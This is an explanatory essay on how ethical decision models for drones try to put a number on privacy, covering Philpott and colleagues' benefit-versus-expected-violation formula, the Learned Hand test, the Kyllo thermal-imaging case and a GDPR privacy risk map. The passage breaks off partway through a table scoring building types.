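# Putting a number on privacy: how decision models for drones and other autonomous systems weigh ethical values that cannot be measured directly

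## Why an autonomous system needs a number for privacy

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions without human instruction, such as a drone that plans its own route or a hospital robot that picks its next task. Engineers who want such a machine to respect privacy have to include privacy in its decision procedure in a form the procedure can process. Privacy has no natural unit, so they must either invent one or find a way to do without it. Drones are the clearest example because they carry cameras over people who never agreed to be filmed.

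*Use of a Value Model to Ethically Govern Various Applications* (Philpott, Kwasa and Bloebaum, 2018) works through a typical decision. A police department wants to use a drone with an infrared camera to look for a murder suspect hiding in a downtown block of flats, and software has to accept or refuse the mission before take-off. The search might catch a dangerous person, but it will also point a heat-sensing camera at the homes of everyone else in the building. The paper's model approves a mission if a score for expected ethical violations stays below a score for social benefit, and it approves this one. An ethical violation is an event in which an action wrongs someone, for instance by recording them inside their home. The harm to the residents cannot be measured directly, so somebody had to supply the numbers for it.

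Software can represent an ethical concern as a yes/no test, a ranking or a score. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys attempts to program ethical behaviour and describes an example of all three. A rule-based system checks every plan against fixed rules and blocks any that would break one. The police drone might have a rule never to aim an infrared camera at a dwelling without a warrant. Nallur points out that the designer has to choose the rules beforehand, and the system copes badly with situations nobody foresaw.

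Ranking plans requires a little more. Nallur describes work from 2016 in which Dennis and colleagues used model checking (a mathematical way of proving that a program has some property) to verify the plans of an autonomous aircraft. The aircraft had to pick a plan that violated no ethical concerns or, if there wasn't one, the plan that violated the fewest. A drone built this way could rank a route past one side of the building above a circuit of all four without measuring how much better the first route is.

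Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) gave a humanoid robot a "consequence engine" that predicted, every few seconds, what the robot's next action would lead to. Any outcome that broke one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics received a negative score, and harm to a human received the largest. Nallur calls this design extremely fragile because one typing error in the code for those scores could reverse the robot's priorities. Designers still want scores when a concern like privacy has to be weighed against something else, such as catching a murderer.

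### What the machine would have to count

Philosophers and lawyers have no single account of privacy, and the drone would count different things depending on which account it used.

US tort law, under which one private party sues another for harm, recognises four kinds of invasion of privacy: intrusion upon a person's seclusion, appropriation of their name or likeness, publicity given to their private life, and publicity that puts them in a false light. The legal scholar William Prosser sorted the court cases into these four kinds in 1960, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) has the same four. Philpott and colleagues adopt this division. A machine that followed it would count wrongful events, but only intrusion can take place while the drone is over the building. The other three depend on what somebody later does with the footage, and the software has to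 produce a score before take-off. Three of the four legal definitions also use the word "unreasonable", and no sensor can detect whether something is unreasonable. This may be why Philpott and colleagues never score the four wrongs separately. Their model instead scores factors such as population density and distance from private property.

A second group of accounts defines privacy as control over information about oneself. It dates back to Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two American lawyers who in 1890 defended a right "to be let alone" against newspapers and the new technology of photography. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present Charles Fried's version, "the control we have over information about ourselves", alongside Ruth Gavison's rival definition of privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person. Suppose the drone records heat images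 of 200 residents and officers look at the images of six. All 200 have lost some control under Fried's definition, but arguably only the six have lost any privacy under Gavison's, because nobody has paid attention to the rest. The privacy count for the same flight could therefore be 200 or 6, and better cameras would not settle which number to use.

Contextual integrity, the theory of the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, rejects the idea that a flow of information is a loss as such. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used it to argue that surveillance in public places can violate privacy. The later and fuller statement in Nissenbaum (2019), *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, has four theses:

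1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and there is no presumption against flow.
2. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care or education.
3. Such a norm has five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition on which the information passes (consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and so on).
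4. The norms themselves answer to a moral test, which looks at the interests of the people affected, at ethical and political values, and at the purposes of the context.

For the police search, the subject is a resident, the sender is the drone unit, the recipient is a detective, and the information is a heat image of a home. The transmission principle might be a warrant, an example Nissenbaum gives, in which a judge authorises the flow after the police show probable cause. Without the warrant, an appropriate flow may become a violation even though the image is the same. None of the ten factors that Philpott and colleagues score for severity and probability records whether the police have a warrant.

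A machine working from this theory would run a yes/no test of whether five values match a stored list of norms. Nissenbaum notes that specialists in formal languages have begun to write languages for such rules. But a mismatch establishes only a *prima facie* violation. Under the fourth thesis, the next step is to consider whether the new practice might be better than the old norm, which takes an argument about interests and purposes. Raw data are also a problem. Nissenbaum concedes that the impulses of a motion detector or bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning, so norms about diagnoses, salaries and votes don't cover them. A single heat reading from an outside wall seems just as meaningless until someone infers that a person is behind the wall.

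Nissenbaum's theory is awkward for any model that assigns a privacy penalty to every flight near a home. She says a tenant who gives a landlord proof of income doesn't trade away any privacy, because the flow of information is appropriate. On her view, a search under a proper warrant might likewise carry no privacy penalty. A theorist who defines privacy as control over personal information would still count the residents as losing privacy.

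Judith Jarvis Thomson was more sceptical in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* (2023), she held that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, such as property rights and rights over one's own person, and that these other rights explain every supposed violation of privacy. If she is right, a privacy score combines different kinds of things under one name. Thomas Scanlon replied that these rights share a basis in our interest in being free from certain intrusions, though he allowed that societies can define the protected zone in many ways.

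Data protection is separate from privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000 covers private and family life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the first formal distinction between the two in an international declaration of rights. A police force could handle a drone's footage with great care, encrypting it, restricting access and deleting it after a week, even though the flight should never have happened. Conversely, a drone with no camera collects no images but can still make people in a garden feel watched. Designers easily confuse privacy with data protection because data protection rules are much easier to program. Software can check encryption and deletion dates, but it is harder to determine whether a flight intruded on anyone's private life.

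### What "non-measurable" can mean

People who call privacy non-measurable may mean several things, and an American case about an infrared camera illustrates most of them. In January 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana scanned his Oregon home with a thermal imager from a car outside. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the home. A magistrate relied partly on the scan to issue a warrant, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the scan was itself a search and was presumptively unreasonable without a warrant.

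The first complaint is that privacy has no unit. The government argued that the imager had picked up no "intimate details". Justice Scalia answered for the majority that protection of the home had never depended on the quantity or quality of what the police learn, so an officer who barely opens the front door and sees only the rug has still searched the house. He also rejected a resolution threshold, such as a rule permitting devices that identify nothing smaller than 36 by 36 inches. A crude imager might reveal when someone takes a nightly bath, while a sophisticated one might reveal only that a closet light is on. Image resolution is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a value nobody can measure directly, and Scalia objected that a cruder image can intrude more on privacy than a sharper one.

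Others mean that privacy has no agreed definition, so two careful people measure different things. The trial court in Kyllo's case found the thermal imager "non-intrusive". Philpott and colleagues classify infrared as an intrusive payload and give it the highest value on that factor, and they give an ordinary camera zero. A designer can settle this by choosing a definition, but everyone who prefers another will reject the score.

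A privacy violation may also involve no observable event. The majority in *Kyllo* pointed out that no officer could know in advance whether a scan would pick up something intimate. Some harms leave no trace even afterwards. *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* (Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe, 2020) cites research on the "chilling effect", in which people who think a drone may be watching hold back from lawful political activity. If someone stays away from a protest for that reason, no incident report records it. Surveys could recover some of the missing information, so of the problems with measuring privacy, this is the one that better measurement is most likely to fix.

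The last possible meaning is that there is no acceptable exchange rate between privacy and other goods. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit exists for them. Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, was willing to weigh privacy against other goods. He thought that monitoring heat and smoke from buildings was a reasonable public service and that the privacy interest was "at best trivial". The majority declined to weigh the importance of what the scan revealed, because in the home "all details are intimate details". Both sides had the same images, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would have changed a vote.

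The ruling covers only devices "not in general public use", a limit that matters for drones. Stevens observed that anyone could already rent a thermal imager by telephone. He found the condition perverse, since the threat to privacy presumably grows as intrusive equipment spreads.

### Scales and expected value

A designer who assigns numbers anyway has to know what kind of numbers they are. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The benefit scores of Philpott and colleagues look like this:

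An ordinal scale treats scores of 5 for police search, 3 for journalism and 1 for hobby flight as equivalent to scores of 50, 3 and 1, because both lists put the three uses in the same order.

Nothing in the first line establishes that a police search does five times as much good as a hobby flight. A ratio scale does support that sort of claim, because it has equal units and a true zero:

Flight A records 4 homes and flight B records 2, so A records twice as many. A count of 0 means that a flight records no homes.

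Expected value is a score for an action whose outcome is uncertain. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results: *E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …*, where the *p*s are probabilities and the *v*s are values.

A 1-in-10 chance of recording 20 residents and the certainty of recording 2 residents both give an expected 2 residents recorded (0.1 × 20 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2).

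By this measure the two flights are equally bad. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the arithmetic is meaningful because residents are counted in equal units. The short form also leaves out the 90% chance that the first flight records nobody, which is harmless only because recording nobody has the value zero. If we replace the 20 residents with an ordinal severity score of 4, the result is 0.4, and it is not obvious what that measures.

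### From a value to a design requirement

Some engineers avoid scoring privacy by building it into the machine. Operationalising a value means replacing it with something a procedure can observe, score or test. The values hierarchy, which Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, does this in stages. Their version has four levels: ethical principles, human values, norms and design requirements.

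One example is a drone that carries medical supplies. The principle is beneficence, or doing good. Under it is the value of privacy, so that people do not feel that the drone is watching them. The norms are the laws and customs about privacy in the public spaces below the route, which differ from country to country. At the bottom is a requirement that an engineer can act on. The drone shall land using ultrasonic sonar, which cannot capture personal data, instead of a camera. If it must have a camera, its software should anonymize the video.

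Anyone can check whether the finished drone has a camera, and nobody had to say how much privacy is worth. But the requirement doesn't fully capture the value behind it, which was that people should not feel watched. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe report that many people believe all drones carry cameras, so a drone without one can meet the requirement and still leave the people underneath as uneasy as before.

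The method also works best where the camera is incidental. A delivery drone can use sonar to land instead. The police drone's purpose is to look at people, so no choice of landing sensor removes the conflict, and somebody has to decide whether a particular flight is worth the loss of privacy.

### The ethical governor

An ethical governor is the software component that makes such a decision. It checks a proposed plan against ethical criteria and blocks the plan if it fails. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known early version for armed military robots and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. His governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out. One process turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is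 near a cultural landmark". Another tests the proposed action against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor stopped the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and that rule applied regardless of the target's military value.

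Arkin's prototype weighed an action only after it had passed the prohibitions. It rated the target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage at one of four levels, then looked up whether the combination was permissible in a table of hypothetical entries. Nallur judges that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to assess whether a response is proportional. The table is not really a counterexample, because a person made that judgement when filling it in.

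Civilian versions kept the mechanism but at first did not cover privacy. Philpott and colleagues list four formal concerns for the aircraft of Dennis and colleagues: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. A drone could hover outside a bedroom window all night without violating any of these rules. Philpott and colleagues added privacy and legality to safety, and replaced the prohibitions with a comparison, so that a high enough benefit can outweigh a violation. They also moved the check from individual actions during the operation to the whole mission before it starts. In the police search, the governor therefore runs once, using what the department knows before the flight about the neighbourhood, the drone and its camera, and what the camera later picks up on the third floor does not change the result.

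## The formula that weighs benefit against expected violation

The check that the police department runs before its flight comes down to one comparison. Philpott and colleagues give each mission a social benefit *B*, a severity *M* (their word is magnitude) and a probability *L* (likelihood). The governor refuses the mission if the expected violation exceeds the benefit:

*M × L > B*

The benefit score comes from a table of mission types. Public service, which covers police and firefighting work, scores 5. Construction and other infrastructure work scores 4, journalism 3, commercial photography 2 and hobby flying 1. The order is based on the reasoning that a mission that might save lives does the most good and one that serves only the pilot does the least.

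Severity is a sum of four factors:

*M* = population density + structures + size of the drone + private property

Each factor scores from 1 to 3, so *M* lies between 4 and 12. Population density stands for both the number of people a crash could hurt and the number whose privacy the drone could invade. Structures are the buildings the drone has to avoid. The size factor covers only drones under 55 pounds. Private property means the number of homes and other private plots in the area.

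Probability is a sum of six factors:

*L* = restricted airspace + closeness to private property + technology readiness + autonomy + obstacle sensors + payload

Each of these factors scores from 0 to 0.15, and higher is worse. A drone gets more points if it flies near an airport or near homes, is poorly tested, is more autonomous, lacks sensors that steer it around obstacles, or carries an intrusive device such as an infrared camera. The sum cannot exceed 0.90 because, in the model, a violation is never certain. The worked examples use only 0, 0.08 (presumably half of 0.15, rounded up) and 0.15.

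Technology readiness and autonomy both start from ten-step scales. Readiness runs from an idea on paper to a fully operational system, and autonomy runs from remote control to a machine that needs no pilot. *Analysis of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems based on Operational Scenarios* (Vidyadharan, Philpott and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same research group, had already applied a value model to autonomous drones. The 2018 paper reuses its graph of the two scales plotted against each other. Autonomy also determines where the governor is located. A highly autonomous drone would carry the governor on board and check its own missions.

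### The hobbyist and the manhunt

Philpott and colleagues work through two missions. In the first, a hobbyist wants to use a DJI Mavic Pro, a small consumer drone, to photograph the landscape around his home in a suburb near an airport. In the second, police search for the murder suspect in the downtown block of flats, using an infrared camera on a drone the department built itself.

| | Possible scores | Hobbyist | Manhunt |
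|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 1–3 | 2 | 3 |
| Structures | 1–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of the drone | 1–3 | 1 | 2 |
| Private property | 1–3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Severity *M*** | 4–12 | **9** | **10** |
| Restricted airspace | 0–0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Closeness to private property | 0–0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Technology readiness | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Autonomy | 0–0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Obstacle sensors | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0 |
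| Payload | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Probability *L*** | 0–0.90 | **0.38** | **0.46** |
| ***M × L*** | 0–10.8 | **3.42** | **4.6** |
| **Benefit *B*** | 1–5 | **1** | **5** |
| Verdict | | refused | allowed |

The hobbyist's expected violation is more than three times his benefit. The paper mistakenly uses two different sizes for the Mavic Pro. The text gives it a size of 2, because it is neither the largest drone on sale nor a micro drone, but the table and the sum use 1. A size of 2 would raise the result to 10 × 0.38 = 3.8, which would not change the verdict.

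Even without the airport, the hobbyist scores 9 × 0.23 = 2.07 and still cannot fly. Closeness to private property alone contributes 0.15, and 9 × 0.15 = 1.35, so no hobbyist could take off in this suburb with any drone, however small and well tested. That is close to a ban on the hobby wherever people live, although the paper presents the case as a judgement about one particular flight.

The manhunt passes by a margin of 0.4. (The printed sum swaps the scores for population density and private property, but the total is still 10.) The department's drone scores 0.08 for technology readiness because it was built in-house and has had only moderate testing. If an official considers it poorly tested and enters 0.15 instead, *L* rises to 0.53 and the expected violation to 5.3. This exceeds the benefit, so the governor blocks the search for the murderer.

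Nor is technology readiness a special case. Four of the ten factors already have their highest score in this example. Raising any one of the other six by a single step produces a refusal:

- drone size or private property from 2 to 3: 11 × 0.46 = 5.06
- technology readiness or autonomy from 0.08 to 0.15: 10 × 0.53 = 5.3
- restricted airspace or obstacle sensors from 0 to 0.08: 10 × 0.54 = 5.4

The private property score is especially easy to dispute. A downtown block of flats gets a 2 and the hobbyist's suburb gets a 3, but an official who counted homes instead of plots of land might well reverse them. Even rounding can change the decision. The police mission comes to 5.06, but if the middle score were exactly 0.075 instead of 0.08, it would come to 11 × 0.45 = 4.95 and the police could fly.

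The expected violation can also equal the benefit. Suppose a news crew wants to film downtown, near an airport and homes, with a thoroughly tested, remotely piloted drone that carries an ordinary camera and obstacle sensors. If the severity is 10, as in the manhunt, and the probability is 0.30, the expected violation is 3, the same as the benefit score for journalism. Philpott and colleagues write in one place that the expected violation may equal the benefit and in another that it must be lower, so it is unclear whether the crew may fly.

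### Learned Hand's barge

The comparison comes from American negligence law. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour owned by the US government. Two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines badly, and six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but nobody knew that it was leaking. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours.

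The barge's owner wanted full damages from the companies behind the tug. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, and Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P × L*. (Hand's *L* is the loss, whereas the *L* in the drone model is the probability.)

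Hand put no numbers into the formula. He weighed the added danger from a storm or a crowded harbour against the concern that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

*B* in this test is the cost of having a man on the barge. Philpott and colleagues correctly describe it as an investment in precaution, but in their model they define it as the social benefit of the mission. They don't discuss this change, which makes the formula a different test.

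Under Hand's test, the value of the *Anna C*'s voyage doesn't matter, because her owner could have made the voyage with a bargee aboard. If *B* had meant the benefit of the whole activity, he could have argued that moving flour for the government in wartime was worth far more than the risk of a barge breaking loose. He would probably have won, and could have gone on leaving his barges unattended.

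The same thing happens with the manhunt. If the police borrowed a fully tested drone from a neighbouring force, the technology-readiness score would fall from 0.08 to 0 and the expected violation from 4.6 to 3.8. Under Hand's formula, they would weigh the trouble of borrowing the drone against the 0.8-point reduction. The value model doesn't make this comparison, since 4.6 is already below 5. A mission with a high benefit score can therefore include violations that the operator could easily have avoided. Conversely, the model rejects a mission that fails, even if a simple precaution might have made it acceptable.

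Like *B*, the probability means something different in the drone model than in Hand's formula. Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that precautions seldom remove a risk altogether, so the *P* in Hand's formula has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. The drone model uses the total probability.

Weil's article nevertheless supplies an argument for the substitution. Courts that apply Hand's test ask whether a driver was careful enough, not whether the trip was worth making. A careful driver owes nothing for the danger that remains, and Weil concludes that people take too many trips because others bear part of the risk. A drone operator could likewise take every sensible precaution and still expose hundreds of residents to an infrared camera for a trivial purpose. Unlike Hand's test, a test that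 includes the benefit of the flight can identify this problem.

But Weil also explains why courts avoid the question. The value of a car trip to the people in the car is highly subjective, and judges and juries cannot estimate it well. Even in business, where benefits have prices, the judge and scholar Richard Posner, the formula's best-known advocate, thought courts should not try to compare the safety of railways and canals. Philpott and colleagues do answer the question, by assigning a single digit to each line of work.

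The two tests also have different consequences for the victims. A finding of negligence leads to compensation, but under the model, the police have no further obligations once the governor has approved the manhunt, and the residents bear the 4.6 points of expected violation themselves. Weil would go further than Hand and hold those who endanger third parties liable for harm even when they have taken reasonable care, dividing the loss according to how much each side contributed to it.

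Hand, whose formula the drone model borrows, doubted both before and after *Carroll Towing* that its three factors could be quantified. He had named them in *Conway v. O'Brien* (Hand, 1940), seven years before he put them into algebra. The case concerned a driver who cut a corner and hit an oncoming car. Hand wrote that none of the factors could be quantified in practice, and that the seriousness of the injury and the interest sacrificed to avoid it generally could not be quantified even in theory. Any solution was therefore a "choice between incommensurables", which the law left to a jury because a jury's decision was most likely to match commonly accepted standards. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1941, but Hand repeated his doubts in another case in 1949.

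Later writers have been more hopeful that courts can apply the formula. *Uncertainty, Insurance and the Learned Hand Formula* (Grossman, Cearley and Cole, 2006), which the drone paper cites for the formula, argues that insurance markets provide much of the information courts need. This is plausible for barges, since insurers have records of what sank and what it cost, but the drone model isn't based on any such record of past flights and the privacy violations they caused.

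*Ooops* (2018), a blog post from the Ohio law firm Sebaly Shillito + Dyer, applies the original test to drones. It keeps *B* as the cost of precaution but objects to the probability. Its author had commanded a US Air Force test wing, where an engineer once assured him that a failure had a probability of 0.0001% and would never happen. He demanded an emergency procedure anyway, and the failure occurred on the first test flight. He therefore sets the probability to 1 and plans for the consequences. This works when *B* is the cost of precaution, because the response is to take more precautions. In the value model, setting *L* to 1 would ground the drone in nearly every case, because *M* is never below 4. The manhunt, for example, would score 10 against a benefit of 5.

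### The patrol and other structural faults

Philpott and colleagues introduce their model by contrasting two ways police might use a drone. A drone does a lot of good when police are chasing a suspect who has gone into hiding. A drone kept over a district all the time in the hope of recording something useful collects information about everyone there without their permission and perhaps without their knowledge. The paper suggests that an ethical governor might stop the constant patrol but allow the manhunt.

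The formula cannot do this, because none of its terms measures time. A patrol over the same downtown block, with the same drone and camera, has the same ten scores as the manhunt. Both missions count as public service, which has a benefit of 5, so both pass with an expected violation of 4.6. If the patrol uses an ordinary camera, which is enough for watching a street, its payload score drops to 0 and its expected violation to 10 × 0.31 = 3.1. Permanent surveillance of a neighbourhood then scores as a smaller violation than a single search for a murderer.

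An official could give the patrol a lower benefit by hand, but the table has no row for it, and the expected violation would still be wrong. If 0.46 were the probability of a violation on one flight, two independent flights would have a 71% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.54² ≈ 0.71). The expected violation would be 7.1, and the governor would block the flights. But the governor checks missions one at a time, so a department can fly every day of the year and pass every check. This also removes most of the advantage of including the activity's benefit in the formula, because Weil's complaint was about the volume of risky activity, and the model cannot count flights.

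Another problem is that the probability factors can sum to zero even when filming could have the chilling effect on protest that Philpott and colleagues themselves cite. Suppose the police film a demonstration in a large public park, far from any airport or private property, with a well-tested, remotely piloted drone that has obstacle sensors and an ordinary camera. All six factors are 0, so the expected violation is 0 however many people are in the park.

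Houses, by contrast, count several times. In the hobbyist's case, the many homes in the neighbourhood are the stated reason for three scores: a 3 on structures and a 3 on private property, which belong to *M*, and 0.15 on closeness to private property, which belongs to *L*. Because the model multiplies *L* by *M*, the same observation affects the result through both factors. Including homes in both is defensible in principle, since the number of homes affects how many people suffer if something goes wrong, while the distance to the nearest home affects how likely that is. A flight could score high on one and low on the other.

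#### A product of sums

The most serious fault in the drone model's arithmetic is that it adds first and then multiplies. Expected cost, like any expected value, is a sum of products, so the fault would remain even if all ten scores were perfect measurements.

Take a flight that can go wrong in two ways. It can crash, with a severity of 1, or it can intrude on someone's home, with a severity of 3. Suppose a crash has a probability of 0.3 and an intrusion 0.1:

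Expected cost: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

Now swap the probabilities, so that the serious violation is also the likely one:

Expected cost: 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.0

The model's method gives the same score, (1 + 3) × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.6, to the flight that will probably crash into a hedge and the flight that will probably film a bedroom.

Multiplying out the brackets shows where the extra amount comes from. With severities *m₁* and *m₂* and probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*,

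(*m₁* + *m₂*)(*p₁* + *p₂*) = *m₁p₁* + *m₂p₂* + *m₁p₂* + *m₂p₁*

The terms *m₁p₁* and *m₂p₂* add up to the expected harm. The other two terms multiply the severity of a crash by the probability of an intrusion and the severity of an intrusion by the probability of a crash, and neither product corresponds to anything that could happen.

The full model has four severity factors and six probability factors, which makes 24 products. Multiplying technology readiness by population density is reasonable, because a poorly tested drone is worse over a dense crowd. Other products are hard to interpret. In the hobbyist's case, closeness to the airport times the amount of private property contributes 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, although being near an airport doesn't make it worse to look into somebody's garden. In the manhunt, the infrared camera times the size of the drone contributes 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, although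 a larger drone doesn't take more revealing pictures. That 0.30 is most of the 0.4 by which the mission passes.

Besides overestimating the expected cost of flights, the formula can rank them in the wrong order. With severities still at 1 and 3, a flight with a 0.1 probability of crashing and a 0.25 probability of intruding has a higher expected cost than the original flight, 0.85 against 0.6, but the formula gives it a lower score, 1.4 against 1.6. A designer could stretch the benefit scale to compensate if the formula overestimated every flight by the same proportion, but no adjustment to that scale can correct the ranking.

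A single multiplication is correct if *L* is meant as the probability that anything at all goes wrong and *M* as how bad it would be, because there is then only one violation to count. This reading works if all the possible violations are about equally bad, but the model combines crashes, trespass into controlled airspace and heat images of people's homes, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally bad.

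Sorting the existing factors into groups would fix this without new data. In one possible arrangement for the manhunt, the safety part multiplies the sum for population density, structures and drone size by the sum for technology readiness, autonomy and obstacle sensors, which gives 8 × 0.16 = 1.28. The privacy part multiplies the sum for population density and private property by the sum for closeness to private property and payload, which gives 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. The legal part is 0 because no restricted airspace is near. The total is 2.78. Entering 0.15 for technology readiness raises it by 0.56, to 3.34, whereas the original formula added 0.70. The difference of 0.14, a fifth of the original rise, came from multiplying technology readiness by private property, two factors that have little to do with each other. The lower total doesn't make the mission more acceptable, because nobody has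 calibrated the benefit scale against totals of this kind.

Adding the penalties also leaves out an interaction that the authors wanted to capture. They write that high autonomy is a safety concern when technology readiness is low, because an immature autonomous drone might malfunction or be hacked. But the formula adds separate penalties for autonomy and immaturity, so a highly autonomous drone gets the same 0.15 penalty for its autonomy whether it is a prototype or has been in service for years.

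### What the authors concede

Philpott and colleagues present their model as a simplified foundation and acknowledge many of its gaps. They assumed the scores in their examples, based on a general impression of the setting. Later versions are supposed to have definite cut-offs, such as the population density that earns a 3, or the distance in feet at which a flight stops affecting the privacy of a home. They also want to add more factors for severity and probability.

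Their main worry is the benefit score. They think that data about the environment and the equipment can eventually determine the other factors, and that even privacy can be quantified by mapping the spaces where people should feel entitled to it, such as their homes. But the social benefit is "solely at the discretion of the researcher or stakeholder", and other people may disagree with it. They note that a change in the probability factors could make even a high-benefit mission unethical, and see this as a reason to divide the benefit into several factors too.

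They caution that the model assumes companies want to reduce the ethical impact of their drones. A company may not care if the penalties are weak or if finishing the job is worth more to it than the consequences. The score then offers little protection, because an operator who wants to fly can choose the lower of two defensible values for any factor, and in the manhunt, doing so for one factor is enough to justify the flight.

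Most of these concessions are about the inputs. Better cut-offs would make the verdict on the manhunt less arbitrary, since two officials would at least enter the same numbers. They would not fix the problems with the patrol or the product of sums. However precisely the distance to the nearest home is measured, the formula still has no term for time and still multiplies the distance score by the size of the drone.

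### The 2023 infringement model

Robert Philpott returned to the problem in 2023 with Eliot Winer, a professor at Iowa State University's Virtual Reality Applications Center (VRAC). Their new model measures "infringement", which VRAC's *Modeling Public Concerns for Unmanned Aerial System Operations* defines as encroachment or trespass on the privileges and rights of civilians. Infringement is measured from the point of view of the person or place that a drone operation affects. The model has separate components for safety, privacy and annoyance, each with equations that turn measurable attributes of the operation into a number.

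Philpott and Winer ran the model on randomly generated operations and a use-case scenario. They also did a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when one input changes. The number of drones in the fleet, their distance from a building, and the duration of the operation affected infringement most. The model separately counts time inside and outside a "structure bubble", which is presumably a zone around each building.

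The 2018 model did not account for duration or fleet size. In the newer model, a constant patrol differs from a manhunt because it lasts longer, and the difference grows if the patrol needs several drones. Time spent close to a building counts separately from time spent elsewhere, so a drone that crosses a district on its way to a fire can score differently from one that hovers outside a window. Distance, which a flight computer can record, replaces the rough judgement behind a score of 0, 0.08 or 0.15. The newer model also adds annoyance, a harm that people may suffer even when the drone neither crashes nor films anyone.

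Separate components should also prevent crashes from being mixed with intrusions, provided that the equations pair each harm's likelihood with its own seriousness. VRAC describes the equations only in outline, so it is unclear whether they do this or how they put safety, privacy and annoyance on the same scale. Treating one point of annoyance as equal to one point of lost privacy would be a human choice, like the 2018 decision to value a police mission at five hobby flights.

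The sensitivity result shows which inputs affect the model's output, given the equations and the ranges from which the simulation drew its values. If the simulated fleets vary from one drone to fifty while the distances hardly vary, fleet size will appear important regardless of what residents think about it. The result can help a designer decide which inputs to measure carefully. Finding out whether people object more to a second drone or to a second hour would take a survey or a field trial.

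The model is narrower in scope than in 2018. Its three components leave out legality, which was one of the original concerns alongside safety and privacy. They also leave out social benefit and any limit above which an operation becomes unacceptable. VRAC says that the analysis only begins the discussion of what good and bad infringement values are. The hobbyist, flying one small drone for ten minutes, would presumably do well on this measure, and a manhunt that kept an infrared camera outside a block of flats for two hours would do worse. A department that wanted to allow the manhunt would still need a benefit score to weigh against the result.

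## Estimating privacy risk from the camera, the map and the flight path

The value model and the infringement model both score a drone operation as a whole, but the risk to privacy changes along the route. A drone that crosses a river and then a hospital garden films almost nobody at first, then films patients. *The Design of GDPR-Abiding Drones Through Flight Operation Maps* (Bassi, Bloise and colleagues, 2019) therefore scores places. Its privacy risk map divides part of central Turin into a grid and gives each cell a score for the privacy risk of flying there.

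The title refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Bassi and colleagues expect most drone flights to need a risk assessment under it, and their map is meant to provide the numbers for that assessment. The building data come from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, so anyone could do the same for another city. The drone is a DJI Mavic Pro, the model the hobbyist wanted to fly in Philpott and colleagues' example.

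### Scoring the buildings

Each type of building receives three scores:

- *D* is the category of personal data, from 0 (none) to 4. Ordinary personal data score 1. Data with extra protection under national law score 2, such as Italian records of who receives public subsidies. Children's data score 3, as do data that reveal religion, politics or ethnic origin. Health, biometric and criminal data score 4.
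- *P* is the probability that processing the data will have bad consequences, from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (likely).
- *I* is the impact on the people concerned, from 1 for an annoyance they easily get over to 4 for harm that may be irreversible.

The raw risk is the product of the three:

*raw risk = D × P × I*

The method multiplies probability by impact, following a handbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a drone collects several categories of data, the method adds their *D* scores before multiplying, but each of the ten building types in the paper has only one category.

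| Building | *D* | *P* | *I* | Raw risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Police office, prison, consulate, pharmacy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Kindergarten | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Church | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 (should be 6) |
| University, museum, library | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

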